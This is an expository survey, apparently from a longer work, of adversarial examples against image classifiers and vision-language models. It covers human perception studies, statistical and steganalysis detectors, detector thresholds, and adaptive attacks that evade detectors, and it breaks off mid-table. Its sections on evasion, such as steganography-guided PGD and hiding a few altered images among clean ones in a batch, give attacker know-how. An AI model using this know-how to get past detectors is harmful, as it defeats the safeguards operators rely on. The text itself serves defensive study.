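People may respond to a perturbation even if it doesn't fool them outright. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random high-contrast patterns. The viewers then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers computed the perturbations on ten image networks, with an added layer that imitated the blur of human peripheral vision. Each value could change by up to 32 levels, which was enough for people to notice but not enough to change what they saw in the picture when they had time to look.

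A perturbation might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture. To test for this, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original succeeded on 57% to 89%. In the cat and dog task, 22 of 35 viewers were also less accurate with the original than with the flipped version.

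In another condition, viewers had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane. They chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance, which a loss of image quality cannot easily explain.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped perturbation, in an experiment with the same design and number of people. They then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to 2 to 16 levels. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

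The most convincing of the three tests used photographs that showed neither cats nor trucks. Each photograph had two versions, one altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Viewers' choices depended on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture. The average bias towards the attacker's target was 5 to 7 percentage points.

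At 2 levels, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations followed it on 85.3%. Telling 52% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence takes about 2,400 answers, so the effect doesn't help someone inspecting a single picture. The effect suggests that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of predictive features. Even at 16 levels, people made few errors when naming the object in a single altered image.

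Earlier evidence on this point was mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often guess the label a network gives to an adversarial image, but many of its images were synthetic patterns or had obvious changes. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once it controlled for the choice of images and the labels on offer. Much of the apparent agreement was probably educated guessing from colour and other superficial features.

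### Why norms are a poor measure of visibility

Most of these experiments use an ℓ∞ norm to limit the size of the change. Detection rates vary so much partly because no such norm measures how visible a change is to people.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether pixel norms measure how visible a change is. Participants used arrow keys to strengthen a change to a picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original, which they could return to at any time. The analysis covers the 42 people who passed every attention check. If a norm measured visibility, all just-noticeable changes to a picture would have the same size in that norm.

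Neither the ℓ2 norm nor the ℓ∞ norm reliably measured whether viewers would notice a change. For the macaw, the median ℓ2 length at which viewers noticed the change was 1,049 for a PGD perturbation (about 2 levels per value) and 4,402 for a change that moved every value equally towards mid-grey (about 8.5 levels per value). The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any value, and on the cat, viewers needed a change of 35 levels to notice a block of 8 × 12 pixels, but only 12 levels for a block of 101 × 101.

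No norm in this family can measure whether a change will be noticed. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture by equal amounts, either at scattered points or around the eyes. The norms depend only on how many values change and by how much, so they give both patterns the same size. The values had to change by 62 levels before viewers noticed the scattered points, but by only 37 before they noticed the change around the eyes.

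*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that a change to an image is easier to see on a flat area than on a textured one, and that the eye is more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. Watermarking software uses a map of just-noticeable differences to make a hidden mark stronger where texture masks it. Some harmless changes have very large norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people barely notice although it can greatly change many pixel values.

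Better measures exist. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal representations of two images, correlated well with how often people spotted a change, across several kinds of attack. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) recommends image-quality metrics over norms. Sen and colleagues rejected measures of both kinds, but their test was stricter because it required equally visible changes to have equal distances. A measure can fail that test and still rank changes fairly well by visibility.

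All of these measures compare two images, so an attacker or a researcher can use them to judge how visible a change is, but a defender who has only one of the images cannot.

### What a statistical test can find

A statistical test can add up weak evidence from every value in an image, much as a network adds up many small changes. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose an inspector knows exactly what the scene should look like, and the camera adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels. An attacker then adds or subtracts 1 level at every value, in a random-looking pattern. Each change is half the noise's standard deviation, so no single value is enough to reveal the attack.

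The inspector subtracts the expected scene from the photograph, which leaves a residual rᵢ at each value. If the inspector knows the attacker's pattern sᵢ, a list of +1s and −1s, the best approach is to multiply each residual by the matching sᵢ and add the results. For a clean photograph, the noise mostly cancels, so the total is around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 × √150,528, or about 776. For an altered photograph, every change adds +1, so the total is around 150,528. The pattern therefore stands out by about 194 standard deviations (150,528 / 776).

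An inspector who knows only the noise level can add up the squared residuals, a total that engineers call energy. Each squared residual averages 2² = 4 in a clean photograph and 4 + 1 = 5 in an altered one. The clean total is about 602,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,195 across photographs. The change adds 150,528, or about 69 standard deviations.

If the inspector does not know the noise level either, they cannot use this test, because they have nothing to compare the total with. The altered photograph looks like an unaltered one with noise of √5, or about 2.24 levels, instead of 2. A cheaper camera or a darker room could easily make that difference. A larger picture would not help, because the inspector could measure the 2.24 more precisely but still would not know what the noise should have been.

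Real inspectors do not know the scene either, so they have to predict each value from its neighbours. In fur or grass, these predictions may be off by 10 levels rather than 2. The table shows the same calculation with errors of that size.

| What the inspector knows | Errors of 2 levels | Errors of 10 levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's pattern | 194 standard deviations | 39 standard deviations |
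| Only the usual size of the errors | 69 standard deviations | 2.7 standard deviations |
| Neither | errors seem to rise from 2 to 2.24 | errors seem to rise from 10 to 10.05 |

Even the 2.7 in the middle row is optimistic. To use it, the inspector would have to know the usual size of the errors to well within half a percent, and prediction errors in real photographs are neither independent nor Gaussian.

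Anyone with the original file could therefore subtract it and find even a change of one level in a single value. The change is hard to find because the defender doesn't have the original and because natural pictures differ from one another by far more than the attacker adds. The defender usually doesn't know the attacker's pattern either, since it depends on the picture and the model. A defender with a copy of a universal perturbation, which is the same for every picture, would be in the much better position shown in the top row.

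### Tests from image forensics

The energy test ignores how neighbouring values relate to each other. Image forensics makes much better use of these relationships, especially in steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures by steganography. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) quotes a remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples are "a sort of accidental steganography", and uses steganalysis to detect several attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's.

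*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) applies one of the simplest and oldest detection methods to handwritten digits. The method predicts each pixel's value by adding half the value of each of the four pixels beside, above and below it, then subtracting a quarter of the value of each of the four diagonal neighbours. If all eight neighbours are 100, the prediction is 200 − 100 = 100, and a pixel that the attacker has raised to 101 differs from it by 1. The method averages these differences over the picture to get a score, giving less weight to areas where the neighbours vary a lot. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training digits, and the method raised no false alarms on new clean digits.

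The table shows the share of PGD examples that this test flagged, with ε on the 0-to-1 brightness scale.

| ε | Attacks on an ordinary network | Attacks on a network trained on adversarial examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |

These changes are large: an ε of 0.10 is about 25 levels out of 255. The test missed every attack at 0.05, even though a digit on a plain black background is an easy case. At 0.30, it missed more than 95% of attacks on the robust network (right-hand column), although it caught nearly all attacks half that size on the ordinary network. Attacks on the robust network changed more pixels in a uniform way, so a pixel's neighbours were still a fairly good guide to its value.

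Modern steganalysis does much better on photographs. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, trained SRNet, a neural network designed to find hidden messages, on 15,651 pairs of clean and attacked images. At a false positive rate of 5%, it flagged between 93% and 95% of the images from four attacks, although the training pairs came only from the simplest, FGSM.

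The PGD changes in this test were tiny. Their average ℓ2 length was 84, the same as changing about one value in 21 by a single level. In the worked example, a change of that size would raise the apparent noise only from 2 to about 2.01 levels. SRNet presumably detects these changes because it has learned how neighbouring values normally relate, and an ordinary attack disturbs those relations.

Ordinary attacks are not designed to evade such tests. They only have to push a picture across the model's decision boundary, whereas someone hiding a message has to make the result look like an untouched picture. Bonnet and colleagues therefore adapted the PGD attack using rules from steganography about which changes are hardest to detect. The average length of the change rose from 84 to 232, still invisible to the eye, but SRNet's detection rate fell from 93.3% to 20.7% because the change fitted the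 picture better.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

An attack usually computes changes in fractions of a level, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels from 0 to 255. Rounding to the nearest level erases any change smaller than half a level and enlarges any change between half a level and one level to a full level. If FGSM moves every value by 0.4, the saved file is identical to the original, whereas a move of 0.6 changes nearly every saved value by a full level.

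Most perturbations contain changes of many sizes. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet and colleagues calculated that rounding shrinks a perturbation in a random direction if its root-mean-square size is below about 0.28 levels, and enlarges it above that. The strongest attacks on ordinary networks often use perturbations near this size, so plain rounding makes many of them fail. When Bonnet and colleagues rounded the altered image of a street sign, the network again classified it as a street sign. They preserved the misclassification by choosing whether to round each value up or down according to the effect on the network's output. With this method, several standard attacks succeeded about as often as they had without rounding.

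Fractional pixel values can also reveal an attack. Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial examples from two 2019 computer-vision conferences, and in 88% of them the attacks produced arrays of fractional values rather than real images. Ordinary 8-bit image files store brightness as whole numbers, so a program that checked for whole numbers would have blocked most of these attacks. The check has to run on the file as it arrives, because a classifier that resizes images also creates fractional values.

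An attacker who has to upload an ordinary image file cannot send fractional pixel values, so this check mainly catches laboratory attacks. It is more useful for showing how experiments can mislead. A detector that does well on unrounded attacks may have learned to recognise the fractions, so its success rate is weak evidence that it would detect attacks sent as real image files.

### Local patches

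Local changes are usually much easier to see than global ones. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people looked at altered images one at a time and judged whether each was "natural and realistic". They accepted 77.3% of the images with a global PGD perturbation and only 19.0% of those with an ordinary adversarial patch, a small area that the attacker can change as much as they like.

A statistical test can also compare a patch with the rest of the picture. Suppose the attacker in the worked example packs a change of the same ℓ2 length into a square of 50 × 50 pixels. Each of the square's 7,500 values must change by about 4.5 levels, which raises the apparent noise there from 2 to 4.9. The noise elsewhere is still 2, so the inspector can see that the square is unusual without knowing anything about the camera. A change spread over the whole picture leaves no untouched area to use as a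 reference.

Natural scenes complicate this comparison, since a strip of grass beside a plain wall also differs from its surroundings. But once inspectors find a suspicious region, they can cover it and see whether the model's output changes. They can't test for a global perturbation this way, because they would have to cover the whole picture.

Attackers can make patches less conspicuous. *Adversarial Camouflage* also tested large changes styled to look natural, and people accepted 80.7% of those images, slightly more than with the global perturbation. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and altered pictures side by side. They picked out 94.5% of the pictures with ordinary patches, but only 4.2% of those with patches designed to be hard to see. The hard-to-see patches also did not show up on attention maps, which highlight the regions that most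 influence a network's answer. A defender who relies on people or attention maps to find patches could therefore miss them.

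## Building a detector for altered inputs

A developer who builds a detector without access to the original pictures has to choose a signal to measure, collect clean data to learn its normal values, and set a threshold. Most research focuses on the signal, but unsuitable clean data or a badly placed threshold can make a good signal useless.

### Comparing predictions before and after simplification

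One of the simplest ways to detect an altered picture is to remove some of its detail and check whether the model's prediction changes. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed running the classifier on the input as received and on a simplified copy. A panda in fewer colours still looks like a panda, so the two predictions for a clean picture usually agree. An adversarial example depends on small differences in brightness that simplification often removes, so its two predictions are more likely to differ.

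Suppose a classifier chooses between panda, gibbon and macaw. For an altered image of a panda, it gives the probabilities (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), so its answer is "gibbon". For the simplified copy, it gives (0.85, 0.10, 0.05). The probabilities differ by 0.83, 0.87 and 0.04, a total of 1.74 out of a possible 2. A clean image of a panda might get (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) before simplification and (0.93, 0.04, 0.03) after, a total difference of 0.04.

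Xu and colleagues simplified pictures in two main ways. Reducing the colour depth rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains that the two methods complement each other, since colour reduction removes small changes to many pixels and the filter removes large changes to a few.

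Rounding can enlarge a change as well as shrink it. With 16 levels instead of 256, the permitted values are 17 apart. A pixel at 104 rounds to 102, and still does if the attacker raises it to 107. But a pixel at 110 rounds to 102, while one at 111 rounds to 119, so a change of 1 becomes a change of 17. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a badly built simplifier can enlarge the perturbation in this way. Colour reduction should work best on pictures like scanned digits, where most pixels are close to pure black or white and far from a rounding boundary.

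In the original tests on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the combined detector was right 99.74% of the time. Half of the test images were clean, and the rest came from FGSM and from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels a lot. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

Another version of the method flags an input only if the predicted label changes. This is simpler, but it ignores changes in the scores that leave the label the same. If the simplified copy of the altered panda had received (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), the label would still have been "gibbon", although the predictions would have differed by 0.94. Both versions need an extra run of the classifier for each simplified copy and can raise false alarms on clean pictures whose label depends on fine detail.

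### Setting the threshold on clean data

The defender can set a threshold for the agreement method without any examples of attacks, by computing the score for, say, 1,000 clean pictures. If 50 of them score above 0.60, a threshold of 0.60 gives a false positive rate of about 5%. If only 10 score above 1.20, a threshold of 1.20 gives about 1%. The altered panda with a score of 1.74 exceeds both thresholds, but the one with 0.94 exceeds only the lower one, so the detector would miss it at the threshold with fewer false alarms.

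These false alarm rates are estimates, so a rate measured at 5% on 1,000 clean pictures could easily be 4% or 6% in use. With only 100 pictures, it could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Strict limits on false alarms matter when attacks are rare, but a limit of one in 1,000 requires tens of thousands of clean pictures, because with fewer, the threshold would depend on a handful of unusual ones.

The clean pictures should come from the same cameras and users as the inputs the detector will check. They should also be new to the classifier, which tends to be unusually confident on its own training data. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, set aside 15% of their labelled training images for this purpose. Because some classes naturally produce higher scores than others, they set a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the value that 95% of clean scores fell below.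 On new clean images, their false positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical.

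### Training a second network on attacks

A defender who has examples of attacks can train a network to recognise them. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) first trained an ordinary classifier and fixed its parameters. They then made an adversarial version of every training image, which gave them equal numbers of clean and altered images. They attached a small network to one of the classifier's middle layers and trained it to tell clean images from altered ones using the classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

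On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ budgets of 1 to 4 brightness levels, this detector was right more than 80% of the time on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is fast and can find patterns that nobody has thought to look for, but those patterns may be specific to the attacks used in training.

An attacker can follow the detector's gradient as well as the classifier's. When Metzen and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector at once, the detector's accuracy fell to near chance while the classifier still got fewer than 30% of the images right. They then trained the detector on new attacks computed against its current version, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. Other detectors of the period had the same weakness, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in 2017.

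*Learning to Verify* extends this kind of training. Its verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far train it to give the correct label for images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. In use, the suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.08, the score is 0.92.

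Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier with attacks designed with knowledge of its rule and allowed to change each value by up to 8/255. The verifier accepted 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier on CIFAR-10, 57% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 51% on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes, with fewer labelled examples). This is a poor result for a security filter, but four older kinds of detector accepted 97% to 100% when attacked in the same way.

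Almost all of the improvement came from training on evasive attacks. In one CIFAR-10 run, leaving out this training raised the share of attacks the verifier accepted from 54% to 99.8%. The "signatures" in the paper's subtitle are patterns of internal activity typical of each class, which the training attacks came to imitate. Using signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but raised the share of attacks it accepted from 51% to 57%.

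Detectors that rely on a classifier's internal features can fail when the defender replaces the classifier, because those features change. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. Its detector summarises the features from four stages of the classifier and examines how the summaries relate to each other. On a new classifier, the unchanged detector had an AUC of 29.9%, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones.

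GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that compares the summaries and trains a small adapter for the new classifier. This raised the average AUC to 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the new training data, training from scratch worked better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. The adapter also needs the old classifier to run alongside the new one, so every check takes more computation.

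All these figures come from attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector, with a budget of 8/255. The detector's AUC was 83.6% against a single-step attack but 91.2% against one with 100 steps. An attack with more steps should be at least as good at evasion, so the longer attacks probably did more to fool the classifier than to evade the detector. A better-balanced attack might therefore lower the average considerably.

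### Measuring distance from clean data

A detector can measure how far an input is from clean data in the model's feature space, instead of learning what attacks look like. Biggio and Roli's robot-vision detector worked this way. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies four such measures to vision-language models, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers and place matching pairs close together.

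The simplest measure, k-NN, is the average distance from an input to its k nearest clean examples. Kernel density estimation measures how densely clean examples surround the input, and a low density suggests that the input may have been altered.

Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much clean data normally varies in each direction:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the input's list of features, μ is the clean average and Σ describes the clean spread. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 5, another has 0.5, and the two vary independently. A shift of 2 in the first gives a distance of 0.4, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 4.

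Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest clean examples, the estimate is

LID = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ / r_max)),

where r_max is the largest of them. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give about 1.7. Neighbours at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give about 26, because they are all roughly equally far away, as can happen when an input lies outside the region that clean data occupies.

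Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks change pictures in directions in which clean pictures rarely vary. They prove that this makes an attacked picture farther, on average, from a random clean picture than another clean picture would be. The proof assumes that attacked pictures lie more than three times as far from the clean region as clean pictures do, but an attacker who knows the detector can try to stay closer.

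The measures often worked extremely well against attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. With an attack budget of 8/255, all four measures reached an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 for one version of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. On ImageNet, k-NN caught 95% of attacks on this model with a false positive rate of at most 1.6%.

The results were worse for ALBEF, a model that also combines picture and text features in another network. When the attack targeted the combined features, the AUC of k-NN on ImageNet fell to 52%. Even when the attack targeted only the picture features, LID flagged 29% of clean images at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of attacks, despite an AUC of 92%.

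Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attacks designed to keep the distance score low. The table gives the AUC for attacks on pictures from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. TCL is a model similar to ALBEF.

| Model | k-NN, ordinary attack | k-NN, evasive attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, evasive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 100.0% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
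| CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

On COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, k-NN scored between 68% and 74% against the same evasive attack, and LID scored between 84% and 93%. k-NN did little better than guessing in half of the table's rows, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust to such attacks. LID did better except on one CLIP model, where it usually rated clean pictures as more suspicious than attacked ones.

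Some of the higher figures for LID may also overstate how well it detects attacks. When the attack targeted ALBEF's combined features, optimising it to evade LID raised the AUC from 74% to 90%. This should not make an attack easier to detect, so the attack may have been poorly optimised. The two tests also used reference batches of different sizes for ALBEF and TCL.

### Comparing a picture with many descriptions

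A vision-language model can also measure how well a picture matches any text. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each picture with 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attack that changes the model's answer from "ship" to "frog" may not adjust the other matches to fit, so the overall pattern can look odd even when the model is confident.

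The detector computes the 70 match scores. It then checks how they spread across the seven categories, whether similar descriptions get similar scores, and how much the pattern differs from that of clean pictures. It also repeats the comparison after slightly shifting, blurring or recolouring the picture, much as the agreement method does. A small network turns the resulting 43 numbers into a suspicion score.

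The repeated comparisons were the most useful addition to the basic category scores. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%, category scores alone caught 74% of PGD attacks, adding the repeated comparisons raised this to 88%, and the full detector caught 93%. The repeated comparisons also added the most running time. A check took about 30 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 6 for a k-NN detector and 13 for a version without the altered copies.

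Against attacks designed to evade the detector, response profiles had an average AUC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. The four distance measures, each tested against attacks designed for it, averaged between 65% and 75%. Response profiles therefore detected such attacks better, though an AUC of about 80% would still mean many missed attacks or many false alarms.

### Testing a batch of inputs

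Weak evidence from single pictures can add up over a batch. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a group of inputs came from the same distribution as clean data. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups:

MMD² = average similarity within the clean group + average similarity within the batch − 2 × average similarity between them.

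The result is 0 if all three averages are 0.60, and 0.18 if they are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50. To check whether 0.18 is unusual, the defender can repeatedly mix the two groups, divide them again at random and recompute the result. If fewer than 5% of these random divisions give 0.18 or more, the test flags the batch. If the clean reference data match normal traffic, this limits false alarms to about 5% without requiring any examples of attacks.

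Grosse and colleagues tried the test on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical records. In most cases, the test flagged a batch of 50 altered inputs in all 200 repetitions. It needed 100 for JSMA on digits, and 500 were not enough when an attack on a decision tree changed an average of one pixel per digit. The test cannot identify which inputs in a batch an attacker has altered, so the researchers also trained models with an extra "outlier" class to detect single altered inputs. These models caught more than 80% of attacks on two of the three datasets, but were slightly less accurate on clean data.

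In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) misses useful evidence because it mostly compares averages. Their test instead measures how widely the model's internal features vary across a batch. It also adds slight random noise to each picture several times and records how much the features change, since altered pictures often lie close to a decision boundary and their features change more. USAD combines the two measurements and sets its threshold by random regrouping.

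The table shows how often each test flagged a batch of altered CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 4/255 and a false positive rate of about 5%. SAMMD is a recent MMD test that also uses the classifier's features. The evasive attacks were designed to fool the classifier while keeping the relevant test's score low.

| Test and attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMMD, ordinary PGD | 29% | 49% | 83% |
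| USAD, ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, evasive PGD | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Spread measurement alone, evasive PGD | 19% | 33% | 61% |

These are the best results against evasion among the 2026 detectors, but an attacker can also hide a few altered pictures among clean ones. Zhou and colleagues found that USAD flagged 90% of batches of 50 pictures when 20 were altered, but only 35% when 10 were. The spread measurement alone caught 78% of the batches with 10 altered pictures, but it was also the easier measurement to evade. Since the mixed batches contained ordinary PGD attacks, an informed attacker could probably hide more altered pictures.

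A batch test also responds to harmless changes, such as a new camera, if they affect the same features. It is better suited to warning an operator that something has changed than to blocking a particular picture.

### Reconstructing the input

A detector can compare an input picture with a cleaned-up version produced by a generative model trained on clean pictures. Some models compress the picture and rebuild it. Diffusion models add random noise and remove it step by step, which can replace the attacker's pattern with more typical detail. The detector flags the picture if the reconstruction differs too much from the input or if the classifier labels the two differently.

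The pixel difference is a weak signal for global perturbations because they are usually much smaller than the model's errors in textured areas such as grass. Comparing the classifier's answers is more promising, and is effectively the agreement method with a more sophisticated simplifier.

Reconstruction doesn't need examples of attacks, but it can be slow, and the model may reproduce the perturbation or remove details that the classifier needs. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) note in *Don't Lag, RAG* that diffusion defences can fail on unfamiliar attacks and large patches. The USAD paper adds that attackers can adapt to a diffusion-based detector by including the diffusion model in their calculations.

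Kazoom and colleagues detect patches without reconstruction. They divide a picture into a grid, search a database of known patches for ones similar to each region, and show the matches to a vision-language model, which judges whether the picture contains a patch. Gemini 2.0 reached up to 98% accuracy. Such a database is much less useful for global perturbations, which usually differ from picture to picture and are not confined to one region that could be looked up.

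### Finding an attack in the query history

An attacker who estimates a gradient through queries has to send many nearly identical pictures. A service can look for this pattern even if no single query appears suspicious.

To detect near-duplicate queries, the service stores a compact fingerprint of each picture, and similar pictures have similar fingerprints. It compares every new query with earlier ones and counts the close matches. The service uses normal traffic to decide how many matches are suspicious. For example, if 999 out of 1,000 ordinary accounts send fewer than 20 near-duplicates a day, it might investigate any account that sends more.

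A service can store fingerprints of past queries and compare new queries with them. This can reveal an attacker's search for an adversarial input before it succeeds, which lets the operator block the account. But storing the history takes space and raises privacy concerns, and harmless queries that resemble each other, such as video frames or repeated uploads, can cause false alarms. Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, which forces the service to compare queries across accounts. They can also crop or rotate the images between queries to change the fingerprints.

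Query histories are little help in detecting attacks computed on another model, because the target may receive only the finished image. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests on commercial models, attacks succeeded almost as often without querying the target during the search, so blocking such queries would have done little to stop that attacker.

### Detecting attacks not used in training

A detector trained on one attack may fail on another, even if neither attack is designed to evade it. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on subtle attacks worked better on other attacks than detectors trained on crude ones. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the one-step FGSM attack was right 61% of the time on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary. A detector trained on DeepFool was right 84% of the time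 on FGSM. Detectors trained on attacks limited to small changes also worked when larger changes were allowed, but those trained on larger changes were much less reliable on small ones.

A detector based on response profiles generalised well to attacks it had not been trained on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it only on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, including one that bends the picture instead of changing its brightness values directly. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Across three datasets and three image encoders, the AUC ranged from 90% to nearly 100%.

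USAD uses no attack examples, so it cannot overfit to them. It caught nearly every batch of 50 altered images from five different attacks when the perturbation budget was at least 4/255. GeoDetect's k-NN score also needs only clean data, although Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used attacked pictures to choose its threshold. Their LID detector is less general because it trains a small classifier on examples of attacks.

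GraphRectify and the verifier were both trained on PGD attacks, then tested on other evasive attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. GraphRectify's average AUC stayed above 83% on all of them. The verifier accepted 51% to 58% of attacks from two methods it wasn't trained on, about the same as for PGD.

The verifier did much worse against an attack whose changes were measured by the ℓ2 norm. When the limit was 3.0, it accepted about 95% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. Picture size may explain part of this difference. An ℓ2 length of 3.0 allows a root-mean-square change of about 14 levels on a 32 × 32 colour picture, but fewer than 5 on a 96 × 96 picture, STL-10's original size.

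## Testing a detector against informed attackers and rare attacks

A detector that catches unfamiliar attacks may still fail when someone tries to evade it, so a useful test must specify what the attacker knows about both the detector and the classifier. The test must also account for how rare attacks are, because almost all the alarms a detector raises in use can be false even if it did well in the laboratory.

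### What the attacker knows about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested detectors against three kinds of attacker. An unaware attacker computes adversarial examples for the classifier without knowing that a detector will check them. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. A fully informed attacker also has the detector's parameters.

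If attackers who are unaware of a detector can get past it, informed attackers can too, since they can ignore what they know. A detector that withstands fully informed attackers should also withstand those who know less, provided the informed attack was a good one. Testing partly informed attackers is therefore only worthwhile when unaware attackers fail and fully informed ones succeed. To simulate partly informed attackers, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained one copy of the detector on each half. They computed attacks on one copy and tried them on the other.

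An informed attacker needs a picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. The usual approach is to combine the classifier's loss and the detector's suspicion score into one number, then follow its gradient within the perturbation budget. Weighting the two is hard. If the suspicion score counts for too much, the search produces pictures that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly. If it counts for too little, the classifier mislabels the pictures but the detector flags them.

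*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an attack counts as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defence is final, so any later change to the detector calls for a new attack. The paper compares this final attack to the test data researchers use to measure a model's accuracy. A defender who keeps adjusting a detector until one attack fails has learned only how to stop that attack.

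### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to recognise attacks. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two ran other statistical tests, and two blurred the picture or added randomness to the network. The test pictures were handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and each attack tried to make the network give a particular wrong label. Since informed attacks nearly always succeeded, Carlini and Wagner judged a detector mainly by how much larger the changes had to be to get past it.

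Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against unaware attackers. The "outlier" class of Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of unaware attacks on digits. But fully informed attacks on it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Their average ℓ2 length rose from 2.05 to 2.26, which is a root-mean-square change of roughly 21 brightness levels instead of 19. Partly informed attacks succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, for which Grosse and colleagues had made no claim, the detector caught 70% of unaware attacks but also flagged 40% of clean pictures.

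The table shows results for four of the detectors. The last two columns give the average ℓ2 length of a successful change, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Pictures | Unaware attacks caught | Change needed without the detector | Change needed by an informed attacker |
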